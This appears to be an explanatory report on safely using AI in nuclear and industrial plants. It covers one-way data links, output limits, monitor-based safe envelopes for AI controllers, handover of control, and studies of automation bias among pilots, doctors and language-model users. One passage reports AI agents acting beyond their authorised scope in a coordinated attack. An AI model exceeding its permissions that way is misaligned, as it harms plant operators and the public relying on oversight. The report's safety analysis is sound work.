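Engineers don't usually measure the failure rate of conventional software either. They can record how quickly a pump wears out, but a program's mistakes are there from the start. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), engineers instead use increasingly rigorous development techniques as the required safety level rises. The number attached to safety software is largely a judgement about how carefully people built it. If regulators accept such a judgement for a protection system, it may seem unfair to demand a measured failure rate from a neural network.

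The demand has some justification, because careful development of conventional software gives reviewers something to check. They can read a rule such as "trip the reactor if the level falls below 20 percent" and confirm that the program follows it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that engineers can vouch for traditional software because they know exactly how it works, but that they don't know this about AI. A developer can follow every step of a strict process and still not know what rule an AI model has learned.

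This reply is weaker for small models. If a model has two inputs and one output, engineers can test it over nearly its whole range. Bye thinks testers can, to some extent, treat machine-learning models like ordinary software, since they can confirm that the same input gives the same output. He doesn't extend this to language models, which can fabricate answers.

### Separating the AI from the plant

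In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or run physical equipment. The voluntary guidance is mainly about security, but much of its advice also limits the damage from an AI system that is simply wrong. Together with the three nuclear regulators' principles, it suggests a design with four parts.

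When conventional systems keep control, readings only have to go from the plant to the AI. CISA recommends that the plant's network push data out to the AI, so that the AI has no standing connection into that network. Where data go on to a business network, the guidance recommends one-way transfer. The strictest version is a data diode. This is an optical link with only a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other, so no signal can travel back through it, whatever the software does.

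**Fixed limits on outputs.** If the AI's output does reach the equipment, conventional logic can restrict it first. Suppose an AI chooses the target water level for a steam generator, and engineers have shown that any target from 48 to 52 percent is safe. A few lines of ordinary code then enforce the rule:

target used = the AI's target, but never below 48 or above 52

If the AI asks for 70, the level controller receives 52. The three regulators note that such limits let people trust the overall design instead of the AI component. But a limit only stops extreme values, so the AI can still choose 52 when 48 would have been better. If it sets several things at once, each setting may be within its limits while the combination is dangerous, so engineers have to show that every combination they allow is safe.

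**A separate protection system.** The plant's existing protection system must not take readings, settings or permission from the AI.

CISA wants every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should decide in advance how bad the AI's performance has to get before they switch it off, and their incident plans should include how to bypass it. For example, a plant could stop using an AI temperature model whenever its predictions are more than 2 degrees off for a minute. The fallback also has to work when it is needed, so someone needs to test it regularly.

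A plant that uses AI only for advice needs the data link and the protection system most. The output limits can still help, because software can reject an impossible recommendation before anyone sees it.

This separation may be harder to maintain than to design. CISA warns that some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. Plant staff could replace an old controller with a newer model and add AI to the conventional layer without realising it. CISA advises buyers to ask for a list of the software components in each product and to insist on control over when AI features are switched on. The list helps only if it is complete and stays accurate after updates.

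Bloomfield and Rushby agree that conventional software should guard AI where possible, but point out that the guard may itself need AI. If a robot uses a camera to avoid people, the guard also has to recognise people, and nobody can write a simple rule for what a person looks like in an image. They want such guards to differ from the systems they monitor and to be demonstrably more reliable. But showing that an AI guard is reliable raises the problem of estimating its failure rate again.

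This objection is serious for self-driving cars but much less so for reactors. A reactor protection system mainly compares pressures, temperatures, water levels and neutron counts with fixed limits, so it doesn't have to recognise anything. This makes nuclear plants unusually well suited to this kind of separation. The argument for it is somewhat weaker in industries where the safety system has to interpret images.

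### Advice that bypasses the separation

A data diode can't stop an engineer from reading the AI's advice and changing the plant. That advice can put more demands on safety equipment, as with the maintenance adviser that causes extra reactor trips, and it can also make the equipment itself less reliable.

Suppose a standby pump has a 1 percent chance each month of developing a fault that nobody notices until the next test. On average, a fault appears halfway between two tests, so

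share of time out of order ≈ monthly chance of a fault × months between tests ÷ 2

A standby pump that is tested monthly is out of order 0.5 percent of the time. An AI system studies the records, finds that the pump nearly always passes, and recommends testing it every six months. With that schedule, the pump is out of order 3 percent of the time. If the plant makes the same change to a second standby pump, each is six times as likely to be out of order, and both are out of order at once about 36 times as often.

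The pumps still have separate motors and power supplies, and the AI still has no connection to either pump, but a single recommendation has weakened both. A plant can guard against this by treating a change to a safety test schedule like a change to the safety system, with an independent calculation of its effect. It can also change the schedule for one pump at a time, so staff can compare the two.

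AI agents make separation harder in a different way. An agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as opening a work order, buying a part or editing a schedule. A plant might tell an agent only to make suggestions, but give it a login that can also change records. AI agents have already acted outside their authorised scope, as AFP reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026), so a plant can't rely on instructions to keep an agent isolated.

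The AI system's login should be read-only, and its link to the plant's network should be physically one-way. CISA also recommends recording an AI system's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them from staff actions. In May 2026, CISA and agencies in five countries issued separate guidance on AI agents that advises starting with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

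With these precautions, the second premise holds for signals and commands, but not for the effects of advice that people follow. The argument therefore also depends on people catching bad advice.

### How many errors a person has to catch

Suppose an AI adviser is wrong in 5 of 100 cases. Staff always follow it when it is right, and when they catch an error, they make the correct decision themselves. Then

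cases that go wrong per 100 = 5 × (1 − share of errors caught)

Without the AI, the same staff would go wrong in 2 of 100 cases. All these figures are invented.

| Share of AI errors that staff catch | Cases that go wrong per 100 | Compared with 2 unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 1 | Half as many |
| 60 percent | 2 | The same |
| 30 percent | 3.5 | 75 percent more |
| None | 5 | Two and a half times as many |

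The software is the same in every row, but it halves the number of mistakes in one plant and nearly doubles it in another. Limiting the AI to advice doesn't determine which result a plant gets. Experiments have repeatedly found that people miss errors made by automated systems even when they have the information to catch them, so a plant shouldn't assume it is in the first row.

The share that staff must catch to do at least as well as they would alone is

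share needed = 1 − unaided error rate ÷ AI error rate

To break even, the people checking the AI's outputs have to catch 80 percent of its errors if it is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, but none if it is wrong in only 2.

Better models may well make human checking unnecessary for some tasks, but the plant would first have to know that the AI's error rate is 2 in 100, including in rare conditions. The formula also counts all errors equally. If the staff's two errors each delay a repair by a day, while the AI's two errors each send a crew to the wrong emergency procedure, the AI is far more dangerous at the same error rate.

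Staff are also unlikely to catch the same share of errors in every kind of case. Suppose four of the AI's five errors occur in difficult cases, where staff catch one in four, and the fifth occurs in a routine case, where they always catch it. They catch two of the five, so three cases go wrong, which is worse than if the staff had worked alone. If the plant had tested its staff only on routine cases, it would have expected them to catch all five.

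The assumption that staff always follow correct advice matters less here. If they rejected 10 of the 95 correct recommendations and decided those cases themselves with the same 2 percent error rate, they would add only 0.2 errors per 100 cases. They could add more if they mostly rejected advice in difficult cases.

Staff can catch more errors if they have information that didn't come from the AI. CISA suggests training them to compare its output with other sensor readings and their own senses, and to know what to do if the output is wrong. For example, an operator who gets a warning about a pump bearing can listen to the pump or check its temperature. If the operator has only the AI's explanation, they may miss an error, because wrong explanations often sound reasonable.

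The third premise is therefore a claim about a particular group of people doing a particular task. A plant has to test it before assuming that an AI adviser is safer than no AI at all.

### Benefits that advice can and cannot deliver

For many tasks, requiring a person's approval takes away very little of the benefit of using AI. CISA gives a fictional example in which AI predicts the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company hopes to cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. With a month's warning, an engineer can spend a day checking the prediction and the company still gets nearly all of the benefit. The same is true when AI searches documents or drafts reports.

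(The example is less careful about risk. The only one it lists is that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed failure seems worse, particularly if something important depends on the generator.)

Other benefits require a control role. An AI controller that adjusts a valve every 10 seconds makes 360 decisions an hour, too many for a person to review carefully. The AI that runs the ENEOS distillation column would lose much of its value if it had to wait for a person's approval. Supporters of AI reactor control hope to run small reactors in remote places with fewer staff, which won't work if the AI needs a full crew to approve its recommendations.

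If these benefits are mostly financial, a hazardous plant could reasonably forgo them to avoid a higher risk of an accident. However, the three regulators give an example in which AI control would make people safer. Workers handle some radioactive materials in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall. An AI system that did the handling might damage the cabinet, but the regulators suggest that this risk could be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers would avoid. If the AI only advised them, workers would still have to handle the materials themselves.

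So the fourth premise is false as a general rule, and the guidance doesn't really treat it as one. CISA tells operators to limit AI control that has no person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them, but it doesn't rule such control out. It says more firmly that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

### AI control inside a safe envelope

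Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that engineers worry too much about making AI safe and too little about using it safely. They accept that nobody can fully guarantee the safety of a powerful neural network, but propose putting it in control inside a system that stays safe when the network fails.

They start with a plant that already has a working controller and an independent safety function, as a nuclear plant does. Engineers then add the AI and a monitor. Several times a minute, or much more often in a fast process, the system goes through these steps:

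1. The monitor reads the state of the plant.
2. If the readings are within set bounds, the AI controls the equipment until the next reading.
3. If they are outside the bounds, the old controller takes over.
4. If the readings still reach the safety limits, the independent safety function shuts the plant down, as it would have done before.

The monitor checks the AI's effect on the plant, not its individual commands, so the AI can try things that a conventional controller wouldn't, as long as the plant stays within the bounds. The design assumes that the AI will fail sooner or later, which avoids the first premise. It also makes no assumptions about how the AI works, so Winther and Fredriksen think the AI could keep learning while it runs the plant.

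The paper treats an AI failure as a problem of reliability rather than safety, because the worst result should be an unnecessary shutdown. This somewhat understates the risk, since every reactor trip gives the protection system another chance to fail, as the turbine example showed. If the AI controller kept learning, the rate at which it causes trips could also change, making earlier estimates outdated. The monitor and the old controller should prevent most of these trips, but the paper gives no measurements of how well they do so. A cautious operator could set a monthly limit on how often the old controller takes over, and switch the AI off if that limit is exceeded.

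Winther and Fredriksen also consider plants without an independent safety function, where the controller itself keeps the process safe. The engineers then have to prove three things:

- The monitor notices trouble and switches control before the plant becomes unsafe.
- The old controller can keep the plant safe from the condition in which it receives it.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

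Showing that the old controller will work as a backup to the AI is harder than it may look. The controller may have years of good results, but those results came from keeping the plant in normal conditions. As a backup, it takes over only after the AI has steered the plant towards trouble.

Whether the switch can happen in time depends on how fast the process changes. Suppose a tank overflows dangerously at 80 percent, the monitor steps in at 60 percent, and the AI can raise the level by at most 0.5 percentage points per second:

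time available = (80 − 60) ÷ 0.5 = 40 seconds

If the monitor needs 2 seconds and the old controller needs 15 to stop the rise, there are 23 seconds to spare. If the level can rise by 5 points per second, only 4 seconds are available and the design fails. A smaller pipe could solve this by slowing the flow. Lowering the bound could also solve it, but would leave the AI less freedom.

The machine-learning tank controller that Bye describes fits this approach well if the level changes slowly enough for something else to intervene. Bye accepts that the safety claim can then rest on the traditional equipment, but still concludes that AI should not operate in the control loop or on safety systems without human oversight. For a fast controller, that oversight can only mean that people set the bounds, watch the trends and decide when to switch it off.

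Within these limits, an AI controller can be a better choice than an AI adviser. Operators may follow bad advice into a situation that no automatic system was designed to correct, whereas good limits have been tested against the kind of mistake the AI is likely to make. The argument for restricting AI to advice is therefore much weaker for a slow, ordinary control loop with independent protection than for the protection system itself.

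### AI that moves control rods in a simulator

Researchers have also tried using AI to control the reactor itself, though only in simulation. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small, 360-million-parameter language model to change a reactor's power by moving its control rods. The model writes out the rod movements as numbers, and a physics simulator calculates how the reactor would respond. A run counts as a success if the power ends close enough to the target, even if the movements differ from those in the model's training examples.

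The model got within 1 percent of the target in 6.0 percent of runs when trained on 1,000 scenarios, and in 92.0 percent when trained on 100,000. With the larger training set, it no longer missed by more than 10 percent in any run. The training examples were balanced across four ways of moving the rods, but the model came to move a single group in 95 percent of runs, apparently because this worked more reliably. After some further training, it also succeeded in over 94 percent of runs on a second, simpler simulator.

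This is an impressive improvement, and missing the target by slightly more than 1 percent does not amount to an accident. But Lee and colleagues evaluated each version of the model on 2,000 runs, so 8 percent means about 160 misses. Even if none of the 2,000 missed badly, the true rate of bad misses could still be as high as about 1 in 700, far above the one in a million that Bye mentions. Each run was also a single manoeuvre under normal conditions, so the tests did not cover faulty sensors or abnormal operation, when a reactor most needs good control.

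Lee and colleagues present the model as a possible component of a larger system of verification, monitoring and defence in depth, not as a safety solution by itself. In a system like Winther and Fredriksen's, the model could propose rod movements and conventional logic would determine whether to allow them. The results don't support giving the model any role in the protection system.

### Handing control between AI and people

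Shared control is a compromise between advice and full AI control. The AI runs the equipment in normal conditions, and a person takes over when something goes wrong. In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) think nuclear plants will move toward shared control and argue that the transfer of control is the main danger.

An example from 2010 involved ordinary automation. At Arkansas Nuclear One, a US plant, a transfer of the control rods from automatic to manual control was not completed properly. Reactor power rose too high within about 40 seconds, and coolant pressure also rose.

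Mascherona and colleagues used STPA, the method for finding dangerous commands, to list ways a transfer of control between machine and person can fail. The machine may not detect its own fault, or may request help only after the critical phase has started. The person may take over without understanding the state of the plant, start a takeover and not finish it, or hand control back while the warning signs remain. The machine may also take control from a person who seems inactive but is thinking.

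That last case extends their list, which includes only the machine acting too late, or failing to act, when a person is incapacitated. It shows why the rules have to work in both directions. The three regulators likewise ask how people will know when to step in, how the transfer will work, and when the AI may regain control.

Time is again the main difficulty. If an operator needs 10 seconds to notice the request, 30 to work out what is happening and 10 to act, the response takes 50 seconds, which is too long for an event like the one at Arkansas. The operator could save some of that time by watching closely throughout, but would then gain little from the AI. People also become slower and less skilled at a task they rarely do.

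Mascherona and colleagues recommend clear takeover procedures, backup equipment, better training and displays that show what the AI is doing. These measures are sensible, but the researchers don't test them, and they assume that AI is suitable for the job. They propose a case study of automated reactor start-up next, which is a good choice because a crew can plan most of the transfers of control in advance and stop between steps.

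Winther and Fredriksen's design has an advantage in an emergency because it hands control to a conventional controller, which has been following the same readings and can take over in a fraction of a second. People can then decide at their own pace whether to return control to the AI. Shared control makes more sense for slow tasks, or for those that no conventional controller can do.

### Simpler technology instead of AI

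Before choosing between advice and control, plant operators can ask whether they need AI at all. CISA tells them to consider first whether an established technology meets their needs. The three regulators give similar advice, because engineers can analyse more of the ways a simple system may fail. The regulators suggest that operators who want an AI aid in a control room should first review the existing standards for control rooms and software, identify what these don't cover, and then fill the gaps, possibly with conventional equipment.

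Winther and Fredriksen give the example of a car staying in its lane. It can use cameras and AI, but it could also follow a cable buried in the road with a few lines of ordinary code, which would be far easier to verify. Somebody would have to bury the cable under every road, however, so the simpler technology isn't necessarily cheaper. It often is cheaper inside a factory, where vehicles use the same few routes every day.

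A fixed alarm on a pump is a more typical case. If vibration above a certain level gives staff two days' warning of a failure, and a replacement takes four hours, a trained model that gives ten days' warning adds little. If the spare part takes a week to arrive, the extra warning may make the model worth having. The plant can keep the fixed alarm in either case, so staff still have two days to act if the model misses a failure.

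Sometimes a simple conventional controller isn't available, as with Bye's chemical tank. That tank is a much better candidate for AI control than a steam generator whose conventional controller has kept the water level steady for decades.

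## How people come to rely on AI advice

Limiting AI to advice works only if people notice when the advice is wrong. Experiments since the 1990s show that they often don't, even with accurate instruments in front of them. In other experiments, people rejected advice that would have helped them.

### Trust, reliance and complacency

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. An operator who distrusts a diagnosis tool may still follow it because she has no better idea. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies reliance because researchers can observe and measure what people do, while trust is internal. A system's trustworthiness is how often its advice is right, and in which kinds of cases.

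Complacency means watching a system less closely because it has worked well so far. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, worries that nuclear safety reviewers may become complacent and stop sampling the evidence behind an AI's findings once those findings have usually been correct.

Automation bias means relying on automated output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to two kinds of error. Suppose an AI tool monitors a plant's pumps. The operator makes an error of omission if the tool misses an overheating bearing and she misses it too, although an ordinary gauge shows the temperature. She makes an error of commission if the tool wrongly reports that a pump is failing and she stops the pump, although the gauges are normal.

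### Measuring appropriate reliance

Reliance is appropriate if people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. This gives four possible outcomes, here with invented numbers for 100 recommendations:

| | Staff follow the advice | Staff don't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | 81 (appropriate reliance) | 9 (under-reliance) |
| **The advice is wrong** | 9 (over-reliance) | 1 (appropriate rejection) |

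The simplest measures come from the two rows:

share of right advice followed = 81 ÷ 90 = 90 percent

share of wrong advice followed = 9 ÷ 10 = 90 percent

The AI is right 90 percent of the time, and the staff follow 90 percent of its advice, whether that advice is right or wrong. Their overall rate of reliance matches the AI's accuracy, but they would do just as well by rejecting one recommendation in ten at random.

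*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three definitions of excessive reliance that researchers use. One of them requires knowing what people would have decided alone. Suppose the staff wrote down their own answers before seeing the advice. In the 10 cases with wrong advice, they were initially right in 8 but abandoned 7 of those answers after seeing the advice. In the 90 cases with right advice, they were initially wrong in 20 and corrected 12.

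| Reliance is excessive if people | In the example | Excessive? |
|---|---|---|
| accept advice more often than it is right | 90 percent against 90 percent | No |
| accept wrong advice more often than right advice | 90 percent against 90 percent | No |
| give up their own right answers for wrong advice more often than they correct their wrong answers with right advice | 88 percent against 60 percent | Yes |

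Whether the same staff count as over-reliant therefore depends on the definition. The last definition is the most informative because it shows what the advice changed. However, asking people for their own answer first may make them less willing to change it, so the result may not match normal use.

The table also has to cover cases where the tool gives no alert. If a tool is supposed to report faults, the absence of an alert amounts to advice that nothing is wrong. An operator who misses a fault because the tool didn't report it has made an error of omission, which belongs in the over-reliance cell.

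Researchers need many cases of wrong advice to measure how people respond to it. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 doctors read 16 written cases, and half of the doctors also received an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. The list contained the correct diagnosis in only eight of the cases. This even split makes it easy to measure responses to both correct and wrong advice, but it is unrealistic because few hospitals would buy a system that fails half the time.

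### Why people stop checking

Checking takes effort, and most checks of a good system find nothing. In simplified form,

expected gain from a check = chance the advice is wrong × chance the check finds the error × cost of the error

As an invented example, suppose that checking a piece of AI advice takes 10 minutes and finds 80 percent of errors, and that each undetected error causes 300 minutes of extra work. On average, a check then saves 240 minutes times the chance that the advice is wrong, so it saves more time than it takes only if that chance is above 1 in 24.

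Users rarely know the real error rate, so they judge by experience. If they use the estimate from the previous section, (failures + 1) ÷ (tests + 2), their view changes like this:

| Correct answers so far, with no errors | Estimated chance of an error | Expected gain from a 10-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10 | 24 minutes |
| 22 | 1 in 24 | 10 minutes |
| 98 | 1 in 100 | 2.4 minutes |

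After 22 correct answers, checking starts to look like a waste of time. But if the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, a check still saves 12 minutes on average. An AI with that error rate has about a 32 percent chance of giving 22 correct answers in a row (0.95 to the 22nd power), so roughly a third of its users would stop checking when they shouldn't. They would then no longer find the errors that could have changed their minds.

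People at a control desk don't do this calculation, but they learn from experience whether checking is worth the time. Stein uses the term "learned carelessness" and notes that a review tool with 95 percent accuracy may cause its worst failures after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. Incentives can also discourage checking. The engineer loses ten minutes on each check, while the company and the people living near the plant bear most of the harm from an accident.

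An early answer can also narrow the search for other explanations. An engineer who reads that a pump has a worn bearing will probably look for vibration. He may find it and stop there, although a blocked inlet can also make a pump vibrate. Siddique raises a similar concern about engineers who start from an AI's list of hazards. In both cases, people check the AI's answer instead of looking for a better one.

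### Students and pilots in flight simulators

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tested how people behave with and without an automated adviser. In the first experiment she describes in *Automation*, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map.

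Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Skitka told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce 6, and gave the wrong instruction for 6.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
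| Missed events, out of the 6 that the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the students' overall performance, but five more correct responses per 100 would not make up for one missed fire. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students who had only the instruments missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, although a glance at an accurate gauge or map would have revealed the mistake.

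The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent, but they still relied too much on its wrong advice. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring tended to make more errors of both kinds.

In Skitka's next experiment, 96 students working in pairs did no better than 48 working alone. However, each copilot also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work, and so was not a dedicated checker.

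Skitka then asked why people follow instructions that the gauges contradict. They might never look at the gauges, or they might look and believe the computer anyway. She wrote scenarios that gave students both readings and the reliability of each. In one, 61 students imagined that they were shift supervisors at a nuclear plant where the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. Skitka scored each decision as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.04, so the students had no general preference for the computer. She concluded that the people in the simulator had mostly failed to check the gauges.

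The students in the nuclear scenario preferred action to inaction. When the computer recommended a shutdown and the gauges looked normal, they leaned towards the computer by an average of 0.36. When the gauges indicated trouble and the computer did not, they leaned towards the gauges by an average of 0.38. This preference for action was stronger if a mistake could release radioactive material. Automated advisers usually recommend an action, so some apparent automation bias may be a preference for acting. At a nuclear plant, this preference often leads to the safer choice, although unnecessary shutdowns also put demands on safety equipment.

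Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who were used to computerised cockpits (*Automation bias*, 1998). Telling some of them that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't prove that a sense of accountability prevents errors.

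Two other results cast doubt on people's own accounts of their checking. Stein reports that some pilots who had said they wouldn't shut down an engine because of a false automated alert did so in the simulator. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions sometimes "remembered" signs of trouble that had not been present. An interview may therefore give a plant a more favorable impression of its operators' checking than a simulator run would.

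### Doctors and wrong computer diagnoses

The pilots and students could have checked the automation against simple instruments, but doctors often have to check a computer's diagnosis against an X-ray or an ECG, which takes skill to read.

Stein discusses a randomised US trial in which 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients read descriptions of people with acute respiratory failure. They saw each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray, then judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two cases without AI, three with a standard AI model, and three with a model that researchers had systematically biased. About half of the participants also received image-based explanations.

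| Help from the AI | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 percent | Not applicable |
| Standard model | 75.9 percent | 77.4 percent |
| Biased model | 61.7 percent | 63.9 percent |

The standard model added 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them, while the biased model cost 11.3 and 9.1 points. Suppose a hospital used the version without explanations and a share of its cases received biased output. The average benefit would disappear when

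share of biased cases = 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 20 percent

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that explanations showed a biased model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet participants who saw these explanations scored only 2.3 points higher than those who didn't. The uncertainty ranges from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so explanations might help a little or not at all. The study also used written cases in an online survey, whereas a doctor at a bedside could order another test.

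Skitka's explanation doesn't fully account for this result. The clinicians had the X-rays and test results, just as her students had both readings in the scenarios, but the biased AI still misled them. This may be because X-rays are harder to interpret than gauges, which leaves clinicians less certain and more likely to accept the AI's answer.

Computers have interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, for decades. In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) had 30 junior hospital doctors read ten ECGs with or without the computer's interpretation. Correct interpretations raised the doctors' accuracy from 53 to 68 percent. When the computer was wrong, their accuracy was 57 percent without its interpretation and 48 percent with it.

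The fall from 57 to 48 percent, often cited as proof of automation bias, was not statistically significant. A stronger result from the same study is that the doctors agreed with the computer's mistakes 68 percent of the time when shown them, compared with 35 percent when they read the same ECGs unaided. The 35 percent figure shows that people make some of the same mistakes independently, so agreement alone is a poor measure of reliance.

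Advice can also change a decision without changing how someone reads the evidence. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 junior doctors a short case description and an ECG, then asked for an interpretation and a treatment plan. A wrong computer interpretation had no effect on how they read the ECG, but the share who recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, rose from 10 to 30 percent. A hospital that only tested how well its staff read ECGs would have missed the harm. A plant could make the same mistake by testing whether operators read the gauges correctly but not what they do next.

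People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have made a mistake. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals in the Interpretation* (2017), a study of 30 doctors and 100 ECGs, found that the doctors' confidence was only weakly related to how well they interpreted the ECGs. If people checked the AI only when they felt unsure, they would therefore miss many mistakes.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 Swedish primary care patients whose ECG software had reported one of these two abnormal heart rhythms. The software was wrong in 89 cases. Doctors failed to correct 36 of these errors (40 percent), and 12 patients received blood-thinning drugs they didn't need. The doctors were treating real patients and didn't know that anyone would study their decisions. However, the study relied on patient records and included only cases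 where the software reported one of the two rhythms, so it doesn't show how often the software and the doctor both missed one.

### Faulty advice from language models

A language model can explain its answer in fluent prose, so a wrong answer may be more persuasive than a wrong label on an ECG. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Half received the original advice, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

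The doctors with the original advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those with the faulty advice scored 73.3 percent. If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, the errors lowered scores by about 23 percentage points in each. All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, so they were better prepared than many users. The sample is small, though, and a product would not normally be wrong in half the cases.

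Doctors can also make more accurate decisions after getting AI advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 US doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, made their decisions, and could revise them after getting help from GPT-4. The researchers randomly chose whether the patient was a white man or a Black woman. Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent in one group and from 63 to 80 percent in the other, according to Stein. Every doctor received AI help, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the questions. The trial also didn't include deliberately wrong advice.

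Liu and colleagues looked at what people do before they submit a wrong answer. They recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, and had them use a language model to rank survival items, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers planted plausible false statements in the model's answers and counted how many ended up in the participants' work. A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, key press and paste.

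People who relied on the model too much often skipped reading the task first, pasted whole sections, and kept returning to the model's answers. Some hesitated and asked a follow-up question but still accepted the false statement. People who relied on it less read the task carefully first, edited what they pasted, and worked more independently once they had checked an answer. Asking the same model a follow-up question is evidently a weak check, because the second answer comes from the source that produced the error.

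However, Liu and colleagues encouraged reliance by setting time limits too tight to meet without the model and telling participants to use it. This makes the results less informative about people's natural habits but perhaps more relevant to a busy workplace.

There is less evidence from industry. Figliè and colleagues had 134 industrial decision-makers answer questions about manufacturing data, using either a chatbot or an ordinary dashboard. The chatbot reduced mental workload and was faster for easier tasks, but these advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither tool was consistently more accurate, and participants didn't prefer the chatbot as the sole basis for later decisions. The preference result reflects only what participants said they would rely on, and the pilots who shut down an engine after saying that they wouldn't are a reason to treat such answers with caution.

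### When people reject good advice

Rejecting good advice can be as dangerous as accepting bad advice. The Tupolev crew at Überlingen received a correct instruction to climb and descended instead.

People seem quicker to give up on an algorithm than on a person after seeing either make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do in their courses. Participants could tie their bonus payment to their own forecasts or to a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than a person.

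Professionals can also get too little from good advice without openly rejecting it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Some doctors may have rejected its correct answers, and others may have asked it poor questions, whereas the researchers wrote careful instructions for the model when they tested it alone.

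Repeated false alarms can make rejection look sensible. Suppose a tool checks equipment 1,000 times and only one check coincides with a real fault. The tool detects 95 percent of faults and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of the other checks:

share of alarms that are real = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.02 × 999) ≈ 4.5 percent

The tool is correct about 98 percent of the time, but only about 1 in 22 of its alarms is real. An operator who ignores the alarms will usually be right but will eventually miss a real fault. The designer could raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but the tool would then miss more faults, and operators who had learned to rely on it to signal faults would probably miss them too. A plant has to decide whether it can better tolerate false alarms or missed faults.

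### The dispute over degrees of automation

Experiments on control rooms and similar workplaces have produced apparently contradictory results. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at a given stage or takes over later stages, such as choosing an action.

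Research on automation has found that as the degree of automation rose, people performed better in routine conditions and had less to do, but when the automation failed, they performed worse and understood less of what was going on. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely to appear when the automation went from helping people interpret information to selecting an action for them. An AI tool that recommends starting a particular pump carries this greater risk because it selects an action, even though it only gives advice.

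In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested whether the trade-off exists in realistic work by studying professional operators in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator. Higher automation did not produce the expected pattern, which was consistent with their doubts about research in artificial settings.

Professional crews might be less vulnerable than students in a laboratory, who usually have a few minutes of practice and no stake in the outcome. Crews have years of training, follow procedures that specify which readings to confirm, and talk to each other while they work. They can also see most of the plant's instruments, whatever the automation is doing. In a plant with hundreds of instruments, other factors, such as the difficulty of the accident, may also matter more than the degree of automation.

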